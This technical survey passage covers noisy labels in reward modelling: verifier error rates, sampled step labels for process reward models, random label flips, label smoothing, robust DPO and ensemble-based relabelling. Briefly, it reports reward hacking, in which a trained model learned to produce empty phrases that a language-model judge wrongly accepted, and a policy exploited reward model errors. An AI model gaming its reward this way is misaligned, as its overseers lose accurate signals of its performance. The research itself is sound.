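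Real error rates vary with the form of the answer, so Cai and colleagues also simulated a checker that rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Training the smallest Qwen model without a correction lowered its average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Accuracy rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. However, Gupta and Joshi report that in a study by Zhu and Kang, where the reference answers were wrong in the same way as the model's own answers, the forward correction failed even though it was given the true error rates.

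Measuring the false-negative and false-positive rates separately also lets researchers compare the harm each error does. Gupta and Joshi cite code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues in which the two rates always added up to 0.7. Accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. False positives can do much more damage when the model being trained learns to trigger them. One language-model judge accepted empty phrases, and 94% of the outputs from the model trained with it became "Thought Process:".

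These measurements depend on the quality of the reference answers. Zhu and Kang collected the answers a model had supposedly gotten wrong and found that 16.4% were correct but had been rejected because the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed. Faulty reasoning can also lead to a correct final answer, so a checker can mark the answer correctly and still miss errors in the solution.

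### Step labels from sampled continuations

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Labeling steps by hand is expensive, so developers often have a language model continue the solution from each step several times and check how often it reaches the correct answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) sampled eight continuations per step and marked a step wrong only if none of them reached the correct answer.

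A correct step can still fail this test when the rest of the problem is hard. If each continuation independently succeeds with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance that one continuation succeeds | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 16.8% |
| 0.1 | 43.0% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% |

At p = 0.2, the chance that all eight continuations fail is 0.8⁸, so about one correct step in six gets the wrong label. Getting this below 1% would take 21 continuations, or 90 at p = 0.05. Over five correct steps, each with p = 0.2 and eight continuations, the chance of marking at least one wrong rises to 60%. Zhang and colleagues remove all steps after the first one marked wrong, so a single false negative also removes the steps that follow it from the data.

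The same rule can accept a wrong step, because a continuation may correct the mistake or reach the right answer by luck. If each continuation has a 0.2 probability of doing so, the wrong step passes 83% of the time. Requiring two successes out of eight would catch more wrong steps, but it would also raise the false-negative rate for correct steps with p = 0.2 from 17% to 50%. When Zhang and colleagues tried higher thresholds, their reward models got worse.

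They then compared models trained on labels from sampling, a language-model judge and people. They tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The models trained on sampling and judge labels scored 40.1 and 46.5, each with 860,000 training samples, while the model trained on human labels scored 56.5 with only 264,000.

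The results on flawless solutions look much as we would expect if the sampled labels contained false negatives. The model trained on those labels recognised 91% of flawless solutions to easy school problems but only 41% of those to Olympiad problems, reporting nonexistent errors in the rest. The model trained on the judge's labels recognised 99% and 97%, respectively. However, sampled labels don't always make a reward model too strict. A model trained on Math-Shepherd, an older dataset that also uses them, recognised 94% of the flawless Olympiad solutions and missed most of the real errors.

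Zhang and colleagues' consensus filter keeps a solution only if sampling and the judge agree on where the first error is. It kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A reward model trained on the kept samples clearly beat one trained on all the sampled labels and roughly matched one trained on all the judge's labels. Since the filter keeps only labels that the judge also gave, this suggests that sampling helped more by selecting a smaller training set than by improving on the judge's accuracy. The filter can't remove errors that both methods make, and it probably discards more of the hard problems, where correct steps often fail the sampling test.

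These differences are easy to miss in a test that scores only final answers. When Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of eight solutions, the model trained on sampled labels scored 65.9% and the one trained on human labels scored 64.9%. A majority vote on the final answer scored higher than both, at 66.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried soft labels, using the share of successful continuations as the target. These did about as well as hard labels on the unfiltered data but clearly worse after filtering. A soft label for a preference pair can represent real disagreement between judges, but a step in a proof is either correct or not, and a target of 0.2 for a correct step mainly reflects how difficult the rest of the problem is for the model generating the continuations.

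Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, score steps without sampling continuations. They measure how much a step raises a language model's log-probability of the correct answer, then subtract the average rise for several plausible wrong answers. This took 84% less time than sampling and scored 58.8 on PRMBench, another test of step-by-step judgement, against 38.8 for sampling. The method can still undervalue correct steps. A correct but routine step receives a low score if it barely changes these probabilities, and scores for the first steps are noisy because the model is still far from an answer.

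## Random label flips and losses that correct for a known flip rate

Most losses designed for noisy preference data assume random label flips at a single rate ε. A checker that rejects an answer because of a full stop doesn't fit this assumption, because it makes the same mistake every time. When the assumption holds, the effect of the errors on a reward model and the correction for it can both be derived with simple algebra.

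### How flips shrink the margin

If careful judges prefer response A to response B with probability p, random flips at rate ε change the share of labels favouring A to (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the share is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

With enough data, a reward model fits the probability in the noisy labels, so its margin between A and B is about log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 instead of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. A still scores higher than B, as it would for any ε below 0.5.

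| True preference for A | Margin without flips | Margin at ε = 0.2 | Margin at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Label flips shrink the margins of strong preferences the most. Small margins are multiplied by about 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 at ε = 0.2. Large margins shrink more because no observed probability can exceed 1 − ε, which limits the margin to log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39 at ε = 0.2. The margin in the bottom row is 2.1 times the one above it without flips, but only 1.3 times with 20% flips. If every margin shrank by the same factor, a developer could compensate by weakening the penalty that keeps the language model close to the reference model, but weakening the penalty cannot restore the lost difference between strong and moderate preferences.

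Flips also make each label less informative. A flip rate of ε multiplies a label's advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2ε, and the number of labels needed to detect a small advantage grows with the inverse square of that factor. Compared with clean data, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%.

### Accuracy and win rates under added noise

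Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped randomly chosen labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped.

Their own figures are less reassuring. With 30% of labels flipped, the models reached between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. Guessing gets half the pairs right, so even a model that learned nothing would keep much of its best accuracy. The lowest figure is for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF. If its best accuracy was about 72%, like that of the DPO model Yeh and colleagues tested on this dataset, the flips reduced it to about 57%.

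HH-RLHF also had wrong labels before Shen and colleagues added any. If 25% of the labels were already wrong, flipping a random 30% of all labels would make 40% wrong, because some of the flips would correct existing errors.

The effect on confidence was clearer. As the flip rate rose, the models' predicted probabilities on the benchmark RewardBench moved towards 0.5, as the formula above implies. At ε = 0.3, the ideal prediction for a noisy label never exceeds 0.7. Calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, also improved, falling from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% flips for a model trained on UltraFeedback. The noisy labels made the model less overconfident, but it learned nothing new from them. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can reach a calibration error of zero by always predicting the average label.

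Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the quality of the language model's responses instead. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, used them to label pairs of summaries and dialogue responses, and added noise to the labels. They then trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO and counted how often its responses scored higher than those of the same model before DPO.

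Adding ten percentage points of noise reduced this win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The win rate was above 50% when 45% of the labels were wrong, but fell below 50% when the labels were completely random.

The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest, because the large losses Gao and colleagues report occur only at noise rates where Shen and colleagues also expect trouble. The choice of measure also matters. Suppose a reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, one response is truly better, and a share ε of the labels is flipped. The ideal DPO margin is then log((1 − ε)/ε). This margin equals β times the logarithm of the factor by which the odds between the two responses change. Gao and colleagues used β = 0.5, so the odds of getting the better response become ((1 − ε)/ε)²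 to 1.

| Flip rate | Ideal margin | Odds of the better response | Probability of the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 81 to 1 | 99% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The margin stays positive in every row except the last, so accuracy at ranking the pair would be 100% in those rows. The probability of getting the better response still falls, by 5 points between flip rates of 10% and 20% and by 19 points between 40% and 50%. This resembles the pattern that Gao and colleagues found. With limited data, ranking accuracy also falls, so the difference in measures probably explains only part of the gap. Neither study applied both measures to the same models.

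### Filtering out close pairs

Gao and colleagues tried two other types of noise. In one, the probability of a wrong label depended on the gap between the true scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the other, they added random errors to the scores and labelled pairs using the noisy scores. At the same overall noise rate, both did about as much harm as random flips.

Filtering, however, kept a pair only if Gao and colleagues' true reward model gave one response at least a certain probability of being better. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the data but consistently improved results for the two types of noise that depend on the gap, where most errors are in close pairs. For example, when Gao and colleagues set the Bradley–Terry noise on summaries to an overall rate of 20%, a pair at the 0.8 threshold had an 18% chance of a wrong label, compared with 50% for an exact tie.

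The filter did not help against random flips, which are as common in clear pairs as in close ones. A threshold of 0.99 made the results worse for every type of noise because it left too little data.

These results are a best case, because the filter used the same reward model that defined the true scores. A developer has only an imperfect model, which may be wrong about which pairs are close. Gao and colleagues also ignored which response in each pair scored higher. They could have compared this with the labels to remove every flipped one, but that would have left no noise to study.

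Stronger regularisation did not reduce the harm from flipped labels. Increasing β, which keeps the language model closer to the reference model, sometimes made it worse. The calculation above suggests that this is because flips already make the model change too little, and a higher β makes it change even less. At a flip rate of 40%, doubling β from 0.5 to 1 would reduce the odds of the better response from 2.25 to 1.5. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly harmed performance.

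### How far more data makes up for noise

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the benefit of a reward model grows with the number of comparisons, M. They trained smaller models on up to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and the large model scored its choices. The highest score each small model achieved grew roughly as √log M.

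In the noisy version, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random using the Bradley–Terry probability for the two scores. This changed 33.6% of the labels, but the growth pattern remained. For the smallest model, √log M explained 95.1% of the variation, down from 99.2% without the noise, and log M fitted the noisy results about equally well. These figures describe the shape of the curve and don't measure how much the noise reduced reward.

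A third of the labels favoured the lower-scoring response, but the flip rate, as defined here, was zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the lower-scoring response sometimes wins, so the ideal margin for such labels is the true margin. Random flips at the same rate would cap every margin at 0.68. We therefore can't tell much about the damage from a noise rate unless we also know what a correct label would have been.

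The slow growth of √log M may help explain why moderate noise often seems harmless in large datasets. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. If 20% random flips only made each label worth 1/2.8 of a clean one, they would lower √log M by about 4% at 300,000 comparisons, and 40% flips would lower it by 14%. This is only a rough extrapolation, since Aouad and colleagues did not test random flips.

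Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, give a theory of when models remain accurate despite noisy labels. They analyse DPO and related losses after a limited number of training steps. In their setup, prompts form two clusters in the model's internal representation space, with opposite preferences between two one-token responses. The theory covers random flips and also noise in which labels follow the Bradley–Terry model but become more random as a parameter ω increases.

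If the clusters are compact and far enough apart, the error rate stays near zero until ε is close to one half. The gap between one half and the ε at which errors start to rise shrinks roughly as √(log N/N), where N is the number of samples. Above that ε, the error rate increases approximately linearly and reaches 50% at ε = 0.5. If the clusters are more spread out, the amount of data needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in the calculation above.

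Im and Li tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about an AI system's attitudes. The cluster centres were 18.3 apart for the first set and 5.1 apart for the second, and accuracy on the first set held up to higher flip rates. Robustness also depended on the model. On the second set, an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had a distance of 7.2 and was more robust, while a smaller model had a distance of 3.3 and was less robust.

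Ordinary preference pairs compare whole texts, so the theory may not transfer directly, but it fits one observation by Shen and colleagues. HH-RLHF contains many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, and for three of the four models they tested, flips caused the largest proportional loss of accuracy on HH-RLHF.

### Label smoothing

More data can reduce the random error that flips cause, but not the shrinkage of the margins. Label smoothing gives every pair the same soft label, 1 − ε, so the loss becomes

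(1 − ε)L(w,l) + εL(l,w).

Here L(w,l) = −log σ(m) is the usual loss, and L(l,w) = −log σ(−m) is the loss with the label reversed. Eric Mitchell, one of the developers of DPO, proposed using this loss with DPO in 2023 and called the result conservative DPO (cDPO). The same loss works for a separate reward model.

The derivative of the loss with respect to m is σ(m) − (1 − ε), which is zero at m = log((1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 0.2, training on a pair with a single label stops at a margin of 1.39, whereas training with a hard label would keep widening the margin forever. This limits both overfitting and the damage from a wrong label.

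But label smoothing adds to the shrinkage from flips. In the example with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, 74% of the labels favour A and have a target of 0.8, while the other 26% have a target of 0.2. The average target is 0.644, which corresponds to a margin of 0.59. Plain training on the noisy labels would have given a margin of 1.05, and the true margin is 2.20.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, relate the smoothed loss to the actual probability of a noisy label. With σ(m) in place of p, the formula for random flips gives the label a probability of (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the natural loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the natural loss. However, minimising the smoothed loss gives a different answer from minimising the natural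 loss.

The natural loss, which can be called the likelihood correction, does recover the true margin. In the example, it is lowest when 0.8σ(m) + 0.2σ(−m) = 0.74, which gives σ(m) = 0.9. Xu and colleagues use this loss with a separate ε for each pair and prove that, with correct flip rates and unlimited data, it produces the same model as clean labels.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues take another approach. They look for a loss whose average over random flips equals the loss on the clean label. If the clean label favours response w over response l, the new loss L′ must satisfy

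(1 − ε)L′(w,l) + εL′(l,w) = L(w,l),

and the same equation must hold with w and l exchanged. Solving the two equations gives

L′(w,l) = [(1 − ε)L(w,l) − εL(l,w)] / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 for the label as given and −0.33 for its reverse. The label is right four times in five, and the loss is then 1.33L(w,l) − 0.33L(l,w). When the label is wrong, the loss is 1.33L(l,w) − 0.33L(w,l). On average, the L(l,w) terms cancel, leaving exactly L(w,l). The backward correction for automatic checkers uses the same idea. If both error rates were 0.2, it would assign rewards of 1.33 and −0.33.

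Chowdhury and colleagues call the method robust DPO, and the loss also works for training reward models. Its derivative is σ(m) − (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), the same as for cross-entropy with a soft label of 1.33 when ε = 0.2. The model can't assign any pair a probability above 1, but over many labels, the targets of 1.33 when A is preferred and −0.33 when B is preferred average to the correct probability for A. In the example, 0.74 × 1.33 − 0.26 × 0.33 = 0.9, so the margin returns to 2.20.

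The table compares the derivatives for a single label at ε = 0.2. A negative derivative means training widens the margin in favour of the labelled winner.

| Current margin | Plain loss | Label smoothing | Likelihood correction | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.88 | −0.68 | −0.23 | −1.21 |
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| 2 | −0.12 | +0.08 | −0.09 | −0.45 |
| 5 | −0.01 | +0.19 | −0.01 | −0.34 |

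Of these losses, robust DPO responds most strongly to each label, including the wrong ones. As the margin grows, the derivative of its loss with respect to the margin approaches −ε/(1 − 2ε), which is −0.33 at a flip rate ε of 0.2, so a model that memorises a pair can lower its loss without limit by widening the margin. At the same flip rate and a margin of 5, robust DPO changes the scores about 50 times as much per step as the plain loss. Its robustness depends entirely on label errors cancelling when averaged over many labels. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the errors can cancel only through features that many pairs share.

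The likelihood correction, by contrast, has a smaller derivative at a margin of −2 than at 0, because a label that strongly contradicts the model is more likely to be a flip. This reduces the influence of individual wrong labels, but a model with a wrong ranking also learns slowly from correct ones.

Robust DPO also needs many examples to average out label noise, because its corrected loss varies so much. At a margin of 2 in favour of the truly better response, the clean loss is 0.13. With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.54 if the label is right and 2.79 if it is flipped. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average 0.13, but their standard deviation is 1.33, ten times the clean loss. At ε = 0.4, the standard deviation would be 4.9. Chowdhury and colleagues note that leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded if the scores are bounded, and doesn't change which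 model minimises the loss. However, it reduces the useful signal by the same factor as the noise.

Their theoretical guarantee shows the same cost. They consider a simplified language model whose scores depend linearly on d parameters, and assume that the reference model's responses cover the relevant features well. Trained on n pairs, robust DPO then falls short of the best achievable reward by an amount of order

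[1/(1 − 2ε)] × √(d/n).

To keep this bound constant as ε rises, n must grow with 1/(1 − 2ε)². Correcting the loss can restore the size of the margins, but only more labels can make up for the information lost to flips.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on HH-RLHF and on generating film reviews with a desired sentiment, adding random flips to the preferences. Plain DPO got worse at high noise rates, while robust DPO performed better than both plain DPO and cDPO. It also did better at different sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's responses are. They added the flips uniformly, which suits robust DPO better than real annotation errors would. Later comparisons found that robust DPO can do badly under heavy flips.

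### When the flip rate is unknown

The corrections require a value for the flip rate ε, which preference labels alone do not generally reveal. If 74% of many annotators prefer A, p could be 0.9 with 20% flips, 0.74 with none, or 1 with 26%. More labels for the same pair would only confirm the 74%. Labels do put an upper limit on ε, because no response can win more than a share 1 − ε of its labels in the long run. If annotators agree 95% of the time on some pairs, the flip rate for those pairs is at most 5%. To estimate it more precisely, a developer can include pairs with an undisputed winner and count the mistakes.

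Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their theory, but in practice they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on held-out data. If the held-out labels are noisy too, accuracy can still identify the better model, because random flips pull all accuracies towards 50% without changing their order. However, accuracy does not show whether the margins are the right size. The uncorrected loss on such labels would be misleading, because it is lowest for margins that match the noisy labels and so favours no correction.

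Overestimating the flip rate ε can do more harm than underestimating it. Robust DPO fits a preference probability of (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε). In the example, assuming ε = 0.1 when it is really 0.2 gives (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.8 and a margin of 1.39, which is too small but still better than the 1.05 from plain training. Assuming ε = 0.3 gives 0.44/0.4 = 1.1. No margin can produce a probability above 1, so the margin grows without limit, as it already does at an assumed rate of 0.26. The likelihood correction has the same problem, although its gradient fades as the margin grows.

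Dr. DPO, which is based on distributionally robust optimization, does not need a flip rate. It replaces the average loss over a batch with −β′ times the logarithm of the average of exp(−L/β′), where L is the loss on one pair and β′ is a constant the developer chooses. This gives less weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model. At β′ = 1, a pair with a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.88 and one with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.12, before normalisation.

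Im and Li suggest Dr. DPO for datasets with poorly separated preferences, but leave the analysis of noise-robust losses to future work. Dr. DPO's weights depend on the model's own ranking, which is also less reliable in such datasets. Directional errors cause a related problem. In the test where flips favoured shorter responses, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO. *DPO-PRO* (2025) describes many distributionally robust methods as too conservative and computationally expensive. Its method allows for uncertainty only in the preferences, which amounts to penalising the model's overconfidence when the preference signal is weak.

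### Uneven flip rates and ties

Even a correct average flip rate can be wrong for most pairs. Suppose p = 0.9 for every pair, but annotators flip 5% of the labels on easy prompts and 35% on hard ones. If there are equal numbers of each, the average is 20%. On the easy prompts, 86% of the labels favour A, and robust DPO with ε = 0.2 turns this into an impossible probability of 1.1, so the margins grow without limit. On the hard prompts, 62% favour A, which becomes 0.7 and gives a margin of 0.85 instead of the correct 2.20. The correction therefore gives very different margins to pairs with identical true preferences.

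Ranking accuracy is less sensitive to uneven flip rates. Im and Li expect their result for ordinary losses to hold when the flip rate varies between samples, with the average rate replacing the single fixed rate. If a developer only needs the reward model to rank responses correctly, an ordinary loss with more data may therefore work better than a correction based on a poor estimate of the flip rate, as long as the flip rate is below one half for every kind of pair.

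Ties do not fit the flip model, because they have no correct direction to restore. This does no harm when a tied pair has many coin-toss labels, because the corrected probability remains 0.5. When the pair has a single label, robust DPO at ε = 0.2 starts to separate the two equally good responses two-thirds faster than the plain loss, with a derivative of −0.83 at a margin of zero compared with −0.50. Label smoothing separates them more slowly and stops at a margin of 1.39, although the correct margin is zero.

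Ties can also lead a developer to overestimate the flip rate. Suppose 40% of pairs are ties that annotators settle at random, and all other labels are correct. A second judge who also has to pick a winner would contradict half of the labels on ties, or 20% of all labels. If the developer uses 20% as the flip rate, the correction will be wrong for every pair that has a better response, because the true flip rate for those pairs is zero.

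The correction is most harmful when annotators break ties by habit. If they choose the longer of two equally good responses 70% of the time, plain training gives the longer response a reward margin of 0.85. Robust DPO with ε = 0.2 treats the 70% as a stronger preference partly hidden by flips, and raises the margin to 1.61. If annotators choose the longer response 80% of the time, the corrected probability reaches 1 and the margin grows without limit.

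## Finding wrong labels by a vote of several reward models

A correction based on a single flip rate treats every label as equally likely to be wrong. To find the wrong labels, a developer can compare each label with the scores of reward models trained on the whole dataset. If most labels are right, a model will often score the better response higher even when that pair's label is wrong.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF. All ten started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and were trained on the same pairs in different random orders. Each model then scored every pair. The mean of the ten margins is the pair's preference strength, and their standard deviation measures how much the models disagree.

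In one pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", the rejected one is a paragraph of sensible advice, and the pair's strength is −5.86. In another pair, a user asks for a running routine, and the strength is 0.003 because both responses ask what the user has in mind. In a third, the chosen response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one supplies an address. The strength of that pair is 9.16.

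When Wang and colleagues checked these scores against GPT-4's labels, GPT-4's labels matched 16% of the original labels in the weakest group of validation pairs and 96% in the strongest. Flipping the labels in the weakest group would have made 84% of them match GPT-4's. But each group had only 500 pairs, about 3% of the roughly 17,000 in the validation set. Agreement rises with strength, so flipping is less reliable in the rest of the weakest fifth, and little better than guessing where strength is close to zero.

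### What each band teaches a reward model

Wang and colleagues next divided the training pairs into ten equal groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each group. Models trained on the weakest 20% of pairs predicted the validation labels worse than chance. Models trained on the next 20% were about 50% accurate, and those trained on the remaining groups were useful. When Wang and colleagues flipped the labels of the weakest 20%, a reward model trained on those pairs did about as well as one trained on normal data.

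The flipping result adds little to the below-chance result, because reversing every label in a training set reverses the scores a model learns from it. An accuracy of 40% therefore becomes about 60%.

Accuracy below chance also doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. Suppose that the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, every label is correct, and the ten models learn only to prefer longer responses. They will contradict the 30% of labels that favour a shorter response. A new model trained only on those pairs learns to prefer shorter responses and gets 30% of the validation pairs right, or 70% if the labels are flipped before training. Wang and colleagues found this pattern, but in this example every flip replaces a correct label with a wrong one. The comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the ten models learned.

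Training on the strongest tenth of the pairs quickly drove the training loss to zero, but the validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model learning surface patterns. For example, a model could fit many pairs like the one about the singer's address by rewarding any response that begins with "No". *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) also finds that reward models memorise high-margin pairs first, and suggests that this makes the models less robust.

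### Flips, soft labels and adaptive margins

Wang and colleagues tried flipping labels in the weakest groups, using soft labels to limit overfitting, and adding an adaptive margin, which requires a larger score gap for pairs with a higher preference strength.

With an adaptive margin, the loss on a pair of strength μ becomes −log σ(m − μ), where m is the new model's margin. If μ is 3 and m is 2, the derivative is −0.73, compared with −0.12 under the plain loss, so training continues to push the scores apart. (The printed formula subtracts μ outside the logarithm, presumably a misprint, since there it would change the loss but not the gradient.) When μ is negative, the adaptive margin weakens the push towards the label but doesn't reverse it, so the model still learns from a wrong label, only more slowly. At m = 0 and μ = −2, for example, the derivative is −0.12 instead of −0.50.

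On the strongest tenth of the pairs, soft labels kept the training loss from falling to zero. The adaptive margin helped only slightly by itself, but combining it with soft labels worked best. On pairs ranked between 30% and 40%, the adaptive margin gave a small improvement and soft labels had almost no effect, which makes sense because weakening an arbitrary label doesn't reveal which response is better.

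On the full dataset, the standard reward model reached a higher peak accuracy on the original validation labels than the models trained with flips or soft labels. It lost this advantage on labels from GPT-4, which suggests that it had partly learned the annotators' errors. Wang and colleagues also trained language models without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point. With the standard reward model, or with one that used only an adaptive margin, the language model began to drift rapidly late in training. With flips or soft labels, the drift stayed steady. (The report also adds a contrastive loss, which a later section covers.)

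### Turning strength into a target

Later in 2024, in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang and colleagues replaced the separate treatments with one formula. It converts the strength μ of each pair into a soft label,

q = σ(μ),

and trains a new reward model with the usual soft-label loss, which is lowest when m = μ. The soft label therefore also sets a margin for each pair, and Wang and colleagues call the method label smoothing using adaptive margin (LSAM).

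The table applies it to three invented pairs, with five reward models instead of ten. The targets are for the response the annotator chose.

| Margins from five models | Strength | Standard deviation | Target with flipping | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.4, −1.8, −2.1, −1.5, −2.2 | −2.0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 3.6, 2.5, 3.1, 2.2, 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.95 |

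If the new model starts with a margin of zero on each pair, the original hard labels give a derivative of −0.50 for all three pairs. The soft labels give +0.38 for the clearly negative pair, −0.02 for the pair near zero and −0.45 for the clearly positive one. Training on the soft labels then reverses the order of the first pair, leaves the second almost tied and separates the third until its margin reaches 3.

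The formula leaves out the standard deviation. If nine models give a pair a margin of −0.5 and the tenth gives it +5, the strength is 0.05 and the soft label 0.51, even though nine of the ten margins contradict the annotator's label. Counting votes would have marked this label as probably wrong.

The annotator's choice doesn't enter the formula separately either. If the annotator had picked the other response and the ten models' scores had stayed the same, μ would change sign, but each response would keep the same target. The new model learns to reproduce the ensemble's average, and a human label affects the new model only through its small effect on the ensemble.

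This protects the new model from memorising individual wrong labels, but it doesn't undo the shrinkage that random flips cause. In the earlier example with 20% flips, a well-trained ensemble would give response A a soft label of 0.74, which is its share of the noisy labels, instead of the correct 0.9.

### Results after reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues used the new reward models for reinforcement learning and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the resulting language models with one trained using a standard reward model. Each cell gives wins, ties and losses on 100 prompts.

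| Task | Flipping | Adaptive margin | Soft labels (LSAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 66 / 24 / 10 | 22 / 72 / 6 | 69 / 24 / 7 |
| Helpfulness | 20 / 60 / 20 | 21 / 58 / 21 | 24 / 60 / 16 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 53 / 5 / 42 | 65 / 10 / 25 | 64 / 8 / 28 |
| Summaries of news articles | 53 / 12 / 35 | 49 / 15 / 36 | 61 / 5 / 34 |

Flipping helped most with harmlessness, which fits the audit by Yeh and colleagues, whose committee disagreed with far more labels in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data. Flipping helped less with summaries of Reddit posts. The ensemble gave about 15% of the summary pairs a negative strength, compared with 25% in HH-RLHF, so there were probably fewer wrong labels to correct. For helpfulness, 24 wins against 16 losses could easily be due to chance.

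On MT-Bench, a test with open-ended questions, the average score rose from 5.82 with the standard reward model to 6.32 with soft labels. On the harder Arena-Hard, the model trained with soft labels won 55.3% of comparisons, but its answers there were 14% longer on average. Because AI judges tend to favour longer answers, some of the improvement may come from length.

### When the voters share a mistake

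The ten models learned from the same labels they are supposed to check, so their vote can expose a label that departs from the general pattern, but not a mistake that is part of the pattern.

If annotators choose the longer response in 80% of ties, as in an earlier example, all ten models learn to give it a margin of about 1.39. A tie then has a strength of +1.39 and looks correctly labeled if the annotator chose the longer response, but has a strength of −1.39 and looks mislabeled if the annotator chose the shorter one. Flipping the apparent mistakes makes the longer response win every tie instead of 80% of them. Soft labels keep the original bias, with a target of 0.8 for the longer response in every tie. The standard deviation doesn't reveal this bias, because the models agree.

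Adding more models of the same kind doesn't solve this. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an ensemble stops a language model from exploiting errors in its reward model. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each five times into a reward model. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members shared one, and both worked better than a single model. But in one example, every model in an ensemble gave a good score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question. Wang and colleagues' ten models all came from one pretrained model, so they form the less diverse kind of ensemble.

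Disagreement within such an ensemble can also be a poor predictor of error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its mistakes. Having people label the pairs the models were least certain about worked no better than having them label randomly chosen pairs. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they had all started from the same language model.

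### Peer review between two models

The problem gets worse when a reward model repeatedly selects its own training data, because pairs that fit its current errors have a low loss and stay in the training set. To prevent this, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) train two reward models together in *Two Minds Better Than One*. In each batch, each model picks the pairs with the lowest loss for the other to learn from. Both models see the pairs in order of decreasing margin, which keeps their progress similar.

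They trained 3-billion-parameter models on HH-RLHF and measured accuracy on RewardBench, with and without extra random flips.

| Training method | No added flips | 40% added flips |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 66.5% | 64.4% |
| One model, ordered pairs, no filtering | 73.7% | 71.5% |
| One model that filters its own data | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Two models that filter for each other | 77.6% | 74.4% |

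The model that filtered its own data did worse than the one trained on every pair in order, as we would expect if self-selection reinforces errors. Averaging two independently trained models reached only 68.8% when no label flips were added, so the gain came from exchanging data rather than from having a second model.

However, random flips are a favourable test for this method because the two models make different accidental mistakes, and each can remove some of the pairs that would mislead the other. If annotators prefer long answers, both models instead learn that preference and pass each other the pairs that support it.

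### Voters from outside the dataset

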